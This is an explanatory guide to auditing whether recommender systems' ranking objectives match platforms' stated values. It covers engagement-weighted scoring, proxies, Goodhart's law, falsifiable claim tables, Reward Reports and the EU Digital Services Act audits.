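# Auditing what recommender systems optimise: testing ranking objectives against the values platforms claim to serve

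## What a recommender optimises and what this kind of audit checks

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Social networks, video apps, news sites and online shops all use them, usually to show items the user hasn't searched for. A *stated value* is an aim that a company publicly says its recommender serves, such as keeping people informed or protecting teenagers. Software can't rank items by such an aim unless it is turned into numbers, and on most large platforms the numbers used are mainly predictions of what the user will do next, such as click, reply, share or keep watching. A *specification audit* checks whether the numbers a recommender maximises reflect its owner's stated values.

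### One feed request

The social network X (2026) has published the code of its For You feed and described what happens each time a user opens it. The software first looks up the user's recent likes, replies and reposts and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others are posts from strangers that a model retrieves because they are similar to the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A second model estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, from liking it to reporting it. The software combines those estimates into one score per post, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the list and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent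 material.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes other commercial recommenders as working in much the same way. Fast, rough retrieval methods first cut up to billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand, which a slower model then ranks.

Retrieval matters to an auditor because a ranking model can order only the items that retrieval passes to it. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an experimental film recommender with nine retrieval methods and asked why *Mary Poppins* had missed one user's top ten. Seven of the methods had found the film, and the ranking model had put it fifteenth. Without changing the ranking model, the researchers switched off three retrieval methods, and the film stayed out of the top ten. When they also switched off a fourth, which had not retrieved *Mary Poppins* but had supported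 its competitors, the film rose to sixth.

### The score

The combining step usually takes this form:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, p_a(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $a$ is an action the model predicts, such as a like or a share. The term $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $a$ on the item. The platform multiplies each probability by a *ranking weight* $w_a$ and adds up the results for all the actions ($\sum_a$). This sum is the *ranking objective*. Where a model predicts an amount, such as seconds of viewing, the expected amount replaces the probability.

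*From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes LinkedIn's baseline feed model, which combines its predictions linearly in this way. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), by the Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues, reports that Instagram's does too, though the working version also multiplies some groups of terms together. Weights can be negative, as they are for blocks, mutes and reports on X, which has also released its actual weights. Each weight multiplies a prediction about one user, not a count of what other people have already done.

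A hypothetical video app promises its users "time well spent". Its ranking objective gives each video 1 point per predicted minute of viewing, 2 points times the predicted probability of a like, and 5 points times the predicted probability of a share. For one user, the model predicts that a compilation of car crashes will get 6 minutes of viewing, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 6 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 6.15. The model predicts 3 minutes, a 20% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a share for a lesson on mending a bicycle tyre, which scores 3 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 3.70. The app therefore ranks the crashes above the lesson. If the engineers raised the weight on likes from 2 to 19, the lesson would rank first, by 7.10 to 7.00, with the same videos, user and predictions.

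### Why platforms rank by engagement

*Engagement* is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Stray and colleagues add that people think these behaviours correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Users produce this data by using the product, whereas surveys reach a tiny fraction of them and paid raters cost money, so behavioural records outnumber survey responses and paid ratings by orders of magnitude.

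Ranking by predicted engagement also brings people back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, gathered the evidence after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They distinguish engagement, which concerns a single item, from retention, which is whether the user returns at all. Several platforms told them that users on long-running chronological feeds spent much less time there and came back less, and that the gap lasted for months or years. In public experiments from 2020, roughly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These tests do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds used many other ranking terms and the chronological ones typically kept some quality filters.

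Optimising engagement may also serve users. Jonathan Stray argued in an interview, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That seems right, within limits, so an auditor cannot fail a platform merely for using engagement. But a single click is weak evidence of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply because they are angry, click to find out what an item is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. They add that a like is better evidence of value than a click.

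Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are what people's behaviour appears to show they want, from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want when asked. The two overlap only in part. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) covers 698 news readers with matched records of declared interests and clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests. But over the fuller set of favourite categories, on average only about 23% of all the categories on either list were on both. Neither list can be taken as a reader's true preferences. People misreport what they want and respond to the wording of questions. Clicks are also ambiguous, because once a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned their tastes or shaped them, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require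 knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out. Some values leave no trace in behaviour. A user may want a public sphere fit for democratic debate, but, as *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) notes, there is no button to click that would register this.

Ranking by an imperfect measure can also weaken the measure's link to its aim. This tendency is called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes three forms of it mathematically. The paper defines the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the real goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy, and examines $G$ among items whose $M$ exceeds a rising threshold $m$. In the benign form, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the selected items, but the average goal keeps rising. This happens if $G$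 and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and $G$ varies more. For example, if the two are independent and $G$ has four times the variance of $\xi$, the average goal is about $0.8m$. In the weak form, the goal stalls below its maximum. In the strong form, it falls towards its minimum, as in a constructed example where extreme discrepancies are fairly common and occur with low values of the goal. Watch time on the invented app could behave this way if its longest "views" came from phones left playing while their owners slept. A weak correlation near the top of a feed is therefore not enough to show harm, and an auditor who finds one should check how much of the real goal the top items deliver.

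### Where a value can get lost

Watch time in the invented app is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a value nobody can measure directly. Choosing the proxy is one decision among several. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from political science that separates four levels: a broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. People can then debate whether the definition is right separately from whether the instrument works. A recommender needs a few more levels, because it acts on what it measures.

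| Level | In the invented app | What can go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | "Time well spent" | The phrase is too loose for any evidence to contradict it |
| Concept | The next day, the user is glad to have watched | The company never writes a definition, or settles for "was not bored" |
| Proxy | Minutes watched | People also watch things they regret |
| Training label (the recorded outcome the model learns to predict) | Minutes the player ran, autoplay included | A sleeping user counts as a fascinated one |
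| Ranking weight | 1 per minute, 2 for a like, 5 for a share | Minutes swamp everything else |
| Later adjustment | A boost for live streams | The boost overrides the score |
| Launch metric | Total watch time in a two-week test | A change that users prefer never ships, because it shortens visits |

The way a platform defines its labels affects what its recommender rewards, though labels look like a technicality and are easy to overlook. LinkedIn's model has a label called "Contribution", which is 1 if the member likes, comments on or shares a post, so it records a furious comment and a grateful share identically before any weight is applied. At Instagram, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a viewing would last longer than three quarters of viewings of videos of similar length, because raw viewing time favours some formats over others. Two platforms could both truthfully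 say that they rank by "time spent" and still reward quite different videos.

Adjustments made after the sum can still change the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reads a later version of X's code as multiplying the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and that of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, then reordering the list for variety. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss whether these steps increase or reduce diversity.

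A *launch metric* is the measure a platform uses to decide whether to release a tested change to everyone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "the platform maximises engagement" can mean that engagement is a company-wide goal, a team's goal for six to twelve months, a launch metric checked after a week or two, or a term in the ranking formula. These can differ, but they are connected. Instagram's engineers tune the ranking weights automatically against a few chosen top-level metrics, so a weight there partly reflects what the company was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues list three of six recent additions to Instagram's formula as approved because they increased sessions, or separate visits to the app. Another was launched because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the user does not follow, even though it cut time spent by 0.118%. Launch metrics are not always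 about keeping people longer, so an auditor has to find out which one applied.

The result of a test can also depend on how long it runs. Facebook once removed many of its quality terms, such as the penalty for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active. The feed without those terms would probably have won a launch test of the usual week or two, although it was worse even by the company's own standard of keeping its users.

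### How a specification audit differs from other audits

An accuracy audit checks whether the predictions match what users go on to do. A bias audit checks whether errors or exposure are spread unequally across groups, and a content moderation audit checks whether the platform removes what its rules forbid and leaves the rest. The invented app could pass all three. Suppose its predictions are exactly right for every group and neither video breaks a rule. The user watches six minutes of car crashes, as predicted. The next day the company asks a sample of viewers whether the time was well spent, and 25% say yes for the crashes and 80% for the bicycle lesson. No other order would have scored higher on the ranking objective, but the system fails the specification audit, provided that the survey question is a fair reading of the promise.

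Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this condition functional misalignment, in which a system performs as designed while the signals it optimises diverge from what people value. Lerman also attributes political polarisation and adolescent distress to it, which is a much larger causal claim, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute the effect of social media on mental health. A specification audit does not depend on that claim, because a gap between what a platform promises and what its recommender optimises is a finding whether or not anyone has shown that it causes harm.

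A platform could also choose its objective well and still deliver a poor feed because it predicts badly, in which case the remedy would be better prediction. For example, it might rank by the predicted answer to "was this worth your time?", which is close to the invented app's promise, but predict those answers poorly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models of survey answers typically reach a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers.

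Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act have so far checked disclosure and user control. The law requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and to give users options for changing them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes audit reports by the accounting firm EY. For YouTube, the auditors compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options and concluded that the options had an effect. For Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that users could find and change the setting. These checks are useful, but the invented app could pass them without changing its watch-time objective.

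## Turn the platform's stated values into claims that can fail

TikTok (2023) describes its mission as "to inspire creativity and bring joy". On the same page, it says that its For You feed, the main stream of recommended videos, generally won't show two videos in a row with the same sound or by the same creator. An auditor could check the second statement in an afternoon by scrolling and counting. The mission can't be tested this way, because TikTok hasn't said what it means by joy or how much would be enough. Most stated values look as vague as the mission, so an auditor has to rewrite them as claims that some result would show to be false.

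### Where platforms state their values

Terms of service are a contract with the user, but companies write them largely to limit their own obligations, so the terms seldom promise much about the quality of a feed. Help pages describe the feed's purpose in far more detail, though a company can rewrite them overnight. Engineering posts are the most exact source, but they usually describe one system at one date, with no promise to keep it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and a company that misleads a regulator in these assessments risks breaking the law. Executives often testify to legislatures under oath, though they tend to answer narrowly.

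The wording of a statement can matter more than where it appears. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for a materially misleading statement made anywhere, while vague praise is usually treated as "puffery" and left alone. A specification audit needs only a public statement, but an auditor should record where it appeared, because a feed that doesn't match a sworn answer is a more serious problem than one that doesn't match a slogan.

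The auditor should also keep a dated copy of the platform's statements. Tech Brew (2020) covered a TikTok explainer that sorted signals into strong ones, such as watching a video to the end, and weak ones, such as the type of phone. A TikTok page with similar examples is dated November 2023, and a separate introduction explains the scoring in more detail. An auditor who tests today's feed against the 2020 wording might be testing a claim that TikTok no longer makes.

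### The table of claims

Each row of the table begins with the exact wording of one statement, including any hedges. For example, TikTok says that an account's follower count is not a "direct" factor in its recommendations, but adds that accounts with more followers are still likely to get more views. If the row left out "direct", the audit would test a claim TikTok did not make.

The row then names who is meant to benefit. This needs its own column because the beneficiary can change while a word such as "value" stays the same. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures the value of recommendations by the extra engagement they produce. It explicitly describes its results as capturing value to the firm, and notes that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare but that its model is about choices. A reader who saw only the title could easily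 take "value" to mean value to viewers.

The concept comes next, defined in a sentence that people could disagree with, followed by the observable measure. One goal can have several measures. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), on judging recommenders from the standpoint of everyone they affect, gives the example of sales, which a platform could count in total, by region, or separately for popular and little-known items. A seller of obscure records would care about the separate count, because total sales could rise while that seller's sales fell.

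The remaining columns hold the comparison, the threshold and the result that would refute the claim. If 60% of viewers say they enjoyed a feed, that figure means little without a comparison, such as the figure for a chronological feed or for last year's version. The threshold is the size of difference that counts, and the auditor has to choose it before seeing any data. For TikTok's rule about consecutive videos, "generally" might become "in at least 99% of consecutive pairs", and a repeat rate clearly above 1% would refute the claim. If nobody can fill in the last column, the concept is still too loosely defined to test.

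### One row worked through

TikTok also says its system weights the factors behind its recommendations "based on their value to a user". These factors include user behaviour, captions, hashtags and language settings. TikTok says a strong indicator of interest, such as finishing a longer video, gets more weight than a weak one, such as the viewer and creator being in the same country.

That explanation suggests that a factor has "value" if it helps predict what interests the user. Many users would probably take the phrase to mean that the system gives more weight to whatever does them good, so an auditor shouldn't assume that users share the company's reading. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites research by Dokoupil and Peska showing that what users think a recommender aims for differs substantially from what it optimises.

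The readings differ whenever people are drawn to things they later regret. TikTok's other descriptions don't make clear which one it means. Its introduction to the system defines a video's score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with it, then says the same ranking orders videos from most to least likely to be enjoyed. The auditor can therefore fill in the row twice, once for each reading. The row is shown vertically here because its seven columns would not fit across the page.

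| Column | If "value" means evidence of interest | If "value" means benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "weighted based on their value to a user" | The same |
| Who benefits | The user whose feed it is | The same |
| Concept | The factor shows what the user is interested in now | By the user's own later judgement, the video was worth watching |
| Measure | Straight after the video: "Do you want more like this?" | The next day: "Are you glad you watched this?" |
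| Comparison | Heavily weighted actions against lightly weighted ones | The same |
| Threshold | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Refuting result | "Yes" is rarer by more than 10 points after the heavily weighted action | The same |

The row covers only actions, such as likes and comments, because a user can't be glad of a hashtag in the same sense. It also needs the actual weights, or good evidence of their order.

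Suppose a comment had an invented weight of 8 and a like an invented weight of 3. The next day, the auditor asks viewers about 1,000 viewings that led to a comment but no like, and 1,000 that led to a like but no comment. Viewers are glad they watched 50% of the videos they commented on and 70% of those they liked. The gap is 20 points in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the claim fails if "value" means benefit. With only 100 viewings of each kind, the margin would be about 13 points. The true gap could then be smaller than 10 points, and the auditor would have to record the row as undecided. The claim might still pass if "value" means evidence of interest, because people who comment in anger may well want more of the same.

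If the score is meant to express value to the user, TikTok can't justify a large weight on comments by saying that they are rare. The score multiplies each weight by a probability, and the probabilities already reflect how rare comments are. With these weights, a 3-point rise in the chance of a comment adds as much to the score as an 8-point rise in the chance of a like.

According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the formula in a leaked TikTok document combined likes, comments, plays and time spent. It multiplied predictions by terms marked V, which the DeepLearning.AI article *What makes TikTok tick* takes to mean how much the company values each action. V is undefined, so this is an outsider's guess, but if it is right, the weights express value to the company, and the beneficiary column should list the company too.

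### Does the measure capture the concept?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Stray and colleagues report four tests of it that Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach proposed in 2021 for measurements made by computer systems. The survey question in the worked row, "Are you glad you watched this?", can illustrate them.

A measure has *face validity* if it seems plausible at first sight. The survey question meets this test, but "the player ran for six minutes" does not. A measure has *content validity* if it covers every relevant part of the concept. The survey question does worse here, because a viewer might be glad to have watched each of forty videos and still regret the hour of sleep they lost. An auditor could add a question about the whole session.

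*Convergent validity* is agreement with other accepted measures of the same thing. TikTok lets users press "Not interested" on a video, and they should seldom press it on videos they later say they were glad to have seen. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes earlier work by Milli and colleagues that used a similar button, "show me less of this", as a reference point for working out which other behaviours indicate value. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure is distinct from measures of other things. If survey answers depended on the viewer's mood that day and not on the video, the survey would be measuring mood.

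A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when someone repeats it, when different people do the judging, or when a survey question is worded differently. Reliability alone is not enough, since a count of minutes watched is almost perfectly repeatable but may still be a poor measure of time well spent.

A measure can also be valid for some people and not for others. Stray and colleagues note that if older users read more slowly, the time they spend on an item will make them look more satisfied than they are. An auditor who plans to use viewing or reading time should therefore run the tests on separate groups of users as well as on all users together.

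### Aims the platform does not state

So far the table contains only what the company chose to say. Two published lists help an auditor to notice what it left out.

Stray and colleagues list 31 values that a recommender might serve, from usefulness, privacy and mental health to tradition and environmental sustainability. For nearly every value, they give an example of an indicator and of a design that might promote it. They began with four existing compilations, including a survey of AI ethics documents and a large user research project by the BBC, and added ideas from several ethical traditions. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners come from companies, universities, the media and civil society, then rated and discussed the list. Stray and colleagues don't rank the values or present the list as complete.

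The list is a better source of concepts than of measures. Its example indicator for safety is the belief that most people can be trusted, which comes from the World Values Survey and would give an auditor very little information about one app. Its example for control is agreement with the statement "I feel in control of my news feed". But the same paper cites research in which controls that did nothing still raised users' satisfaction, so a platform could do well on this indicator by adding such a control. It also cites research in which users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked.

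Revenue is not among the 31 values. Stray and colleagues discuss it under usefulness, noting that every recommender must be useful to its operator by some measure. Their example indicators for usefulness are satisfaction surveys and long-term retention. Retention is also a commercial aim, so a company mainly interested in its own income could report retention as evidence of usefulness to users.

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) fills this gap by classifying what platforms may be trying to achieve. It starts from a benchmark of independent advice and sets out fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from that benchmark.

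| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate gains for the platform | Earning from other firms' transactions; selling its own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating space for advertising; learning users' preferences |
| Future gains for the platform | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users or firms depend on its other services; preserving its position as a gateway |
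| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Public statements about a feed mostly concern welfare and safety, two of the fifteen. The table lists engagement as a gain for the platform, though users may benefit from it too.

For every stated value, an auditor can look for an unstated objective that would produce the same feature. TikTok says it shows unfamiliar videos so that users can discover new creators and ideas. It adds that this helps the system gauge what is popular among a wider range of people, which is close to learning users' preferences. The feature can serve both purposes, so the auditor needs a comparison that separates them. If the system kept showing unfamiliar topics to people who had repeatedly rejected them, because its predictions about those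 topics were still uncertain, that would suggest the purpose was learning.

An unstated aim can also sit inside a formula that looks neutral. *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), a second paper by Franck and Peitz, considers a shop that scores offer $i$ for user $u$ as

$$s_{iu} = v_{iu} - \alpha p_i$$

Here $v_{iu}$ is the estimated worth of the offer to the user in money, $p_i$ is its price, and $\alpha$ sets how much the price counts. Suppose one kettle is worth £50 to a customer and priced at £40, and another is worth £45 and priced at £25. With $\alpha = 1$, the shop ranks by what the customer gains after paying, so the cheaper kettle comes first with a score of 20 against 10. If the shop ignores price by setting $\alpha = 0$, the more expensive kettle comes first with 50 against 45.

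A shop could describe the version without prices as ranking by "relevance". Suppose the shop gives customers' gains a weight of $\lambda$ and sellers' profits a weight of $1-\lambda$. If all the offers cost the same to supply, this is equivalent to setting $\alpha = 2 - 1/\lambda$. Full weight on customers ($\lambda = 1$) gives $\alpha = 1$, and equal weight ($\lambda = 1/2$) gives $\alpha = 0$. So ranking by relevance alone gives a pound of the seller's profit the same weight as a pound saved by the customer, which may be defensible but is a different policy from "we put customers first".

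Franck and Peitz warn that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the mechanism behind them, so a ranking that benefits a platform does not prove what the platform was aiming for. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, describe a study by Waldfogel of more than 8 million Amazon search results. Amazon ranked its own products 24 positions higher, on average, than similar listings from other sellers. The advantage shrank after the European Commission designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" in September 2023, which subjected it to stricter competition rules. The timing suggests Amazon could change the pattern when it had reason to, which is stronger evidence than the 24 positions alone. It still doesn't show whether Amazon had set out to favour its own products or had rewarded something they tended to have, such as fast delivery.

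### Reward Reports

An auditor would have less to infer if designers wrote down what they were optimising and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose. It is meant for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The paper argues that many of the risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task at the start, so checking outputs afterwards is not enough. Such a document would also suit recommenders that engineers keep retraining on their own users' behaviour.

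*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the six sections of a reward report. The entries in the last column are for the invented video app that promises "time well spent".

| Section | What the designers record | In the invented app |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when the objective applies, whom to contact | Weights of 1, 2 and 5, in force from March |
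| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the metrics in the objective, the metrics they watch but leave out, known failures | Minutes watched are in; a survey on regret is out |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, what explanations they get, how they can contest a decision | Creators have no appeal if their reach falls |
| Implementation | How they built and scaled the objective, measured its parts and retrain the models | Minutes include autoplay |
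| Evaluation | Tests before launch, how well those tests predict real use, standards to meet | A two-week test of total watch time |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what forces an update, a log of changes | Update if regret passes 20% |

Before deployment, designers explain their goal, why they chose this approach over the alternatives, how they tested it and what would make them reconsider. After deployment, they return to the report at set intervals, or when one of the conditions for reconsidering is met. They log any unexpected behaviour, what they changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues regard this log as the main difference from older forms of documentation, which describe a model or dataset at one moment.

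The separation of performance metrics from oversight metrics is probably the most useful part for an auditor. Performance metrics are those in the objective and any others that designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are those the company monitors but does not optimise, and the designers must explain why they left them out. In the invented app, the report would show that the company measured regret and decided not to rank by it. The log would also show whether the stated goal changed after the results came in.

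Designers write these reports about their own work, and the format doesn't ensure that the entries are true, so an auditor still has to check them against code and records. Outsiders also did part of the work on the published examples. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, the researchers compiled a report from public documents and correspondence with its designers. Their example of a recommender is MovieLens, a film recommendation service run by academics. If a platform has no such report, the auditor can send it the six sections as questions.

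### Vague values, conflicting values and the auditor's own choices

For a value as vague as "bring joy", a sensible first step is to ask the company what it means and record the answer, or the lack of one. The auditor can then test the weakest reading that could still turn out to be false. For joy, this might be that people feel no worse after half an hour on the feed than after half an hour on a feed of generally popular videos. A feed that failed this test would be hard to defend under any stronger reading. If no reading that ordinary users would recognise could turn out to be false, the auditor should record the statement as untestable, and the company should get no credit for meeting it.

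Values can also conflict even when each is clear. TikTok's introduction lists five criteria for its recommender, including respect for local contexts and cultural norms, and neutrality, which TikTok explains as being inclusive of all communities and impartial towards content. These two conflict over a video of a same-sex wedding in a country where most people disapprove of such weddings, and the introduction gives no order of priority. To test which prevails in practice, the auditor can add a row comparing the reach of matched videos of same-sex and opposite-sex weddings. Lower reach for the same-sex weddings would count against neutrality, and equal reach would count against one reading of respect for local norms.

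An auditor who makes a value precise is also, to some extent, choosing it. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about platforms, where the people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what the recommender does. They use hate speech as an example, because people still argue over its definition and every definition has some undesirable side effect. A company that fails an audit can fairly ask why the auditor's definition should count for more than its own.

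The objection is right that somebody has to choose a reading, but the company already chose one when its engineers set the weights, usually without telling anyone. An auditor can do better by publishing several rival readings, with their measures and thresholds, before collecting any data. Plurality, for instance, has several incompatible meanings. If the feed fails under every reading, the verdict hardly depends on the auditor's preferences. If it passes under some and fails under others, the auditor reports each result, and the company can explain which reading it meant. Publishing first also stops both sides from picking the reading that suits the result.

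The auditor still decides which readings go on the list, but can reduce that influence by asking users, creators and the company to propose some. Stray and colleagues describe a project in which the people affected helped define a ranking function for matching surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. They add that people have to accept the process behind a measurement as legitimate, so two equally accurate measures may not be interchangeable.

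Testing more readings also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The published plan should therefore state how many failed tests, and on which readings, would count as an overall failure.

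## Get access to the system and its records

An auditor's relationship to the platform largely determines which records they can get, and so which claims they can test. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. The platform's own staff carry out first-party audits, outside firms it hires carry out second-party audits, and people with no contract with it carry out third-party audits. Insiders see more, but readers have more reason to doubt their independence.

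### What each kind of access can show

The order of a feed reveals little about the objective behind it. The invented video app gives its car crashes a score of 6.15 and the bicycle lesson 3.70, so the crashes rank first. If it ignored likes and shares and counted only predicted minutes, the scores would be 6 and 3 and the order would be the same. From the order alone, an outsider could show that the crashes come first, but not whether likes affect the score.

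| Access | Claims about the objective it can support | Claims it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | The feed responds to a given behaviour, such as lingering on a topic | Which weight or filter caused the response |
| Data and survey answers donated by users | These users saw certain items and did or didn't value them | All users have the same experience, or the objective caused it |
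| Researcher access to platform data | Exposure differs between groups or over time | The company chose a weight for a particular reason |
| Code, weights and model documentation | The score rewards certain predicted actions | Users benefit from what the score rewards |
| Internal experiments and logs | Changing a weight had a certain effect, and a certain metric decided the launch | The change affected something the company never measured |

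Outside observers often use *sock puppets*, which are accounts that researchers run to see what a platform recommends. Meßmer and Degeling describe a study by Haroon and colleagues, who trained 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube by having each one watch 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The researchers concluded that YouTube's recommendations led users, especially right-leaning ones, to biased and increasingly radical content. This is evidence of how YouTube responded to those viewing histories, but it doesn't show what YouTube was maximising. Even well-trained accounts differ from real people, most platforms forbid them, and some systems may detect them and behave differently.

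Donated data comes from real people, who are not always typical users. YouTube users donated their recommendations to a project called DataSkop during Germany's 2021 election campaign. The organisers recruited through public channels, which reached some kinds of user more easily than others. One advantage of donation for a specification audit is that the auditor can ask donors whether they were glad to have seen what the platform showed them.

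Auditors shouldn't rely on the explanations that apps attach to individual items. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites research on TikTok accounts that had never left a comment. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts.

Code and weights are the most direct evidence of what a score rewards, but code changes constantly, and reading it won't show how people use the platform. Access can also come with conditions. When Wilson and colleagues inspected the recruitment company Pymetrics's screening software, critics objected that the company had funded the work and that it covered only technical questions.

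Internal experiments are the best evidence of what a ranking change causes. When Twitter (now X) introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a control group of users off it. Its researchers later found that the personalised version amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones. The comparison didn't show why, so even with this access, explaining the result required other evidence.

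### What the Digital Services Act provides

The strictest rules of the European Union's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of these services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

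Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their recommenders' main parameters in their terms and conditions. An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed these disclosures. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platforms listed the signals they used, but only TikTok and Snap said anything about which counted most, and both named engagement. No platform gave the relative weights of its predictions or the metrics it used to judge its recommenders. X has since published its weights, but an auditor still can't expect an Article 27 disclosure to contain a ranking objective.

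The yearly risk assessments come under Article 34. They must cover "systemic risks", and platforms must also carry one out before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, lists the four categories:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and well-being, and gender-based violence

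The risk assessment must consider how the recommender's design affects each risk. Under Article 35, the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These measures can include testing and changing the recommender. Platforms must publish the assessments and keep the supporting documents for three years in case regulators ask for them.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit. Auditors are entitled to all relevant data, including data on algorithms. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains that if auditors find deficiencies, the platform must correct them, document the corrections and be re-evaluated.

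Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance. It also lets "vetted" researchers request data if their work helps to detect or understand systemic risks or to assess the measures against them. This condition limits specification audits, because the Act covers risks and not promises in general. Researchers probably have no claim to TikTok's data to study whether it brings joy, but they have a much better case if they ask whether ranking by watch time harms teenagers' well-being, which may require many of the same records.

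### What the published audits tested

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. These audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. Under this standard, auditors inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* argues that these methods suit controls that stay the same until somebody changes them, whereas recommenders keep retraining on new data.

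For recommenders, the auditors mainly checked that user settings existed and that public descriptions were accurate. EY compared YouTube's model documentation and code with its published list of main parameters and found that they matched. This does test compliance with Article 27, but an accurate list can still omit how much each parameter counts. KPMG couldn't determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the audit period, because it didn't have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders.

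EY's report on YouTube also gives no opinion "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn, and reads them as a surrender. The firms had examined some aspects of these systems, so "surrender" may be a little strong, but their reports are not evidence that a ranking objective is sound.

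The auditors often took their criteria from the company. Holznagel found that EY, in its report on Facebook, copied the legal text and added "management's definition" of its terms where one existed. For handling complaints, for example, Facebook defined "without undue delay" as 72 hours. According to the 2025 audit report on X, the company is responsible for determining which obligations apply to it. These definitions weaken the audit, but outsiders can copy them into a table of claims as the company's own reading of the law.

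In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on parts of Articles 34 and 35, which include some of the most important duties, because the Commission was already investigating those companies. They reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 explicitly allows an auditor to skip a duty under investigation. Holznagel has the better argument, since an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence available and say what might change it.

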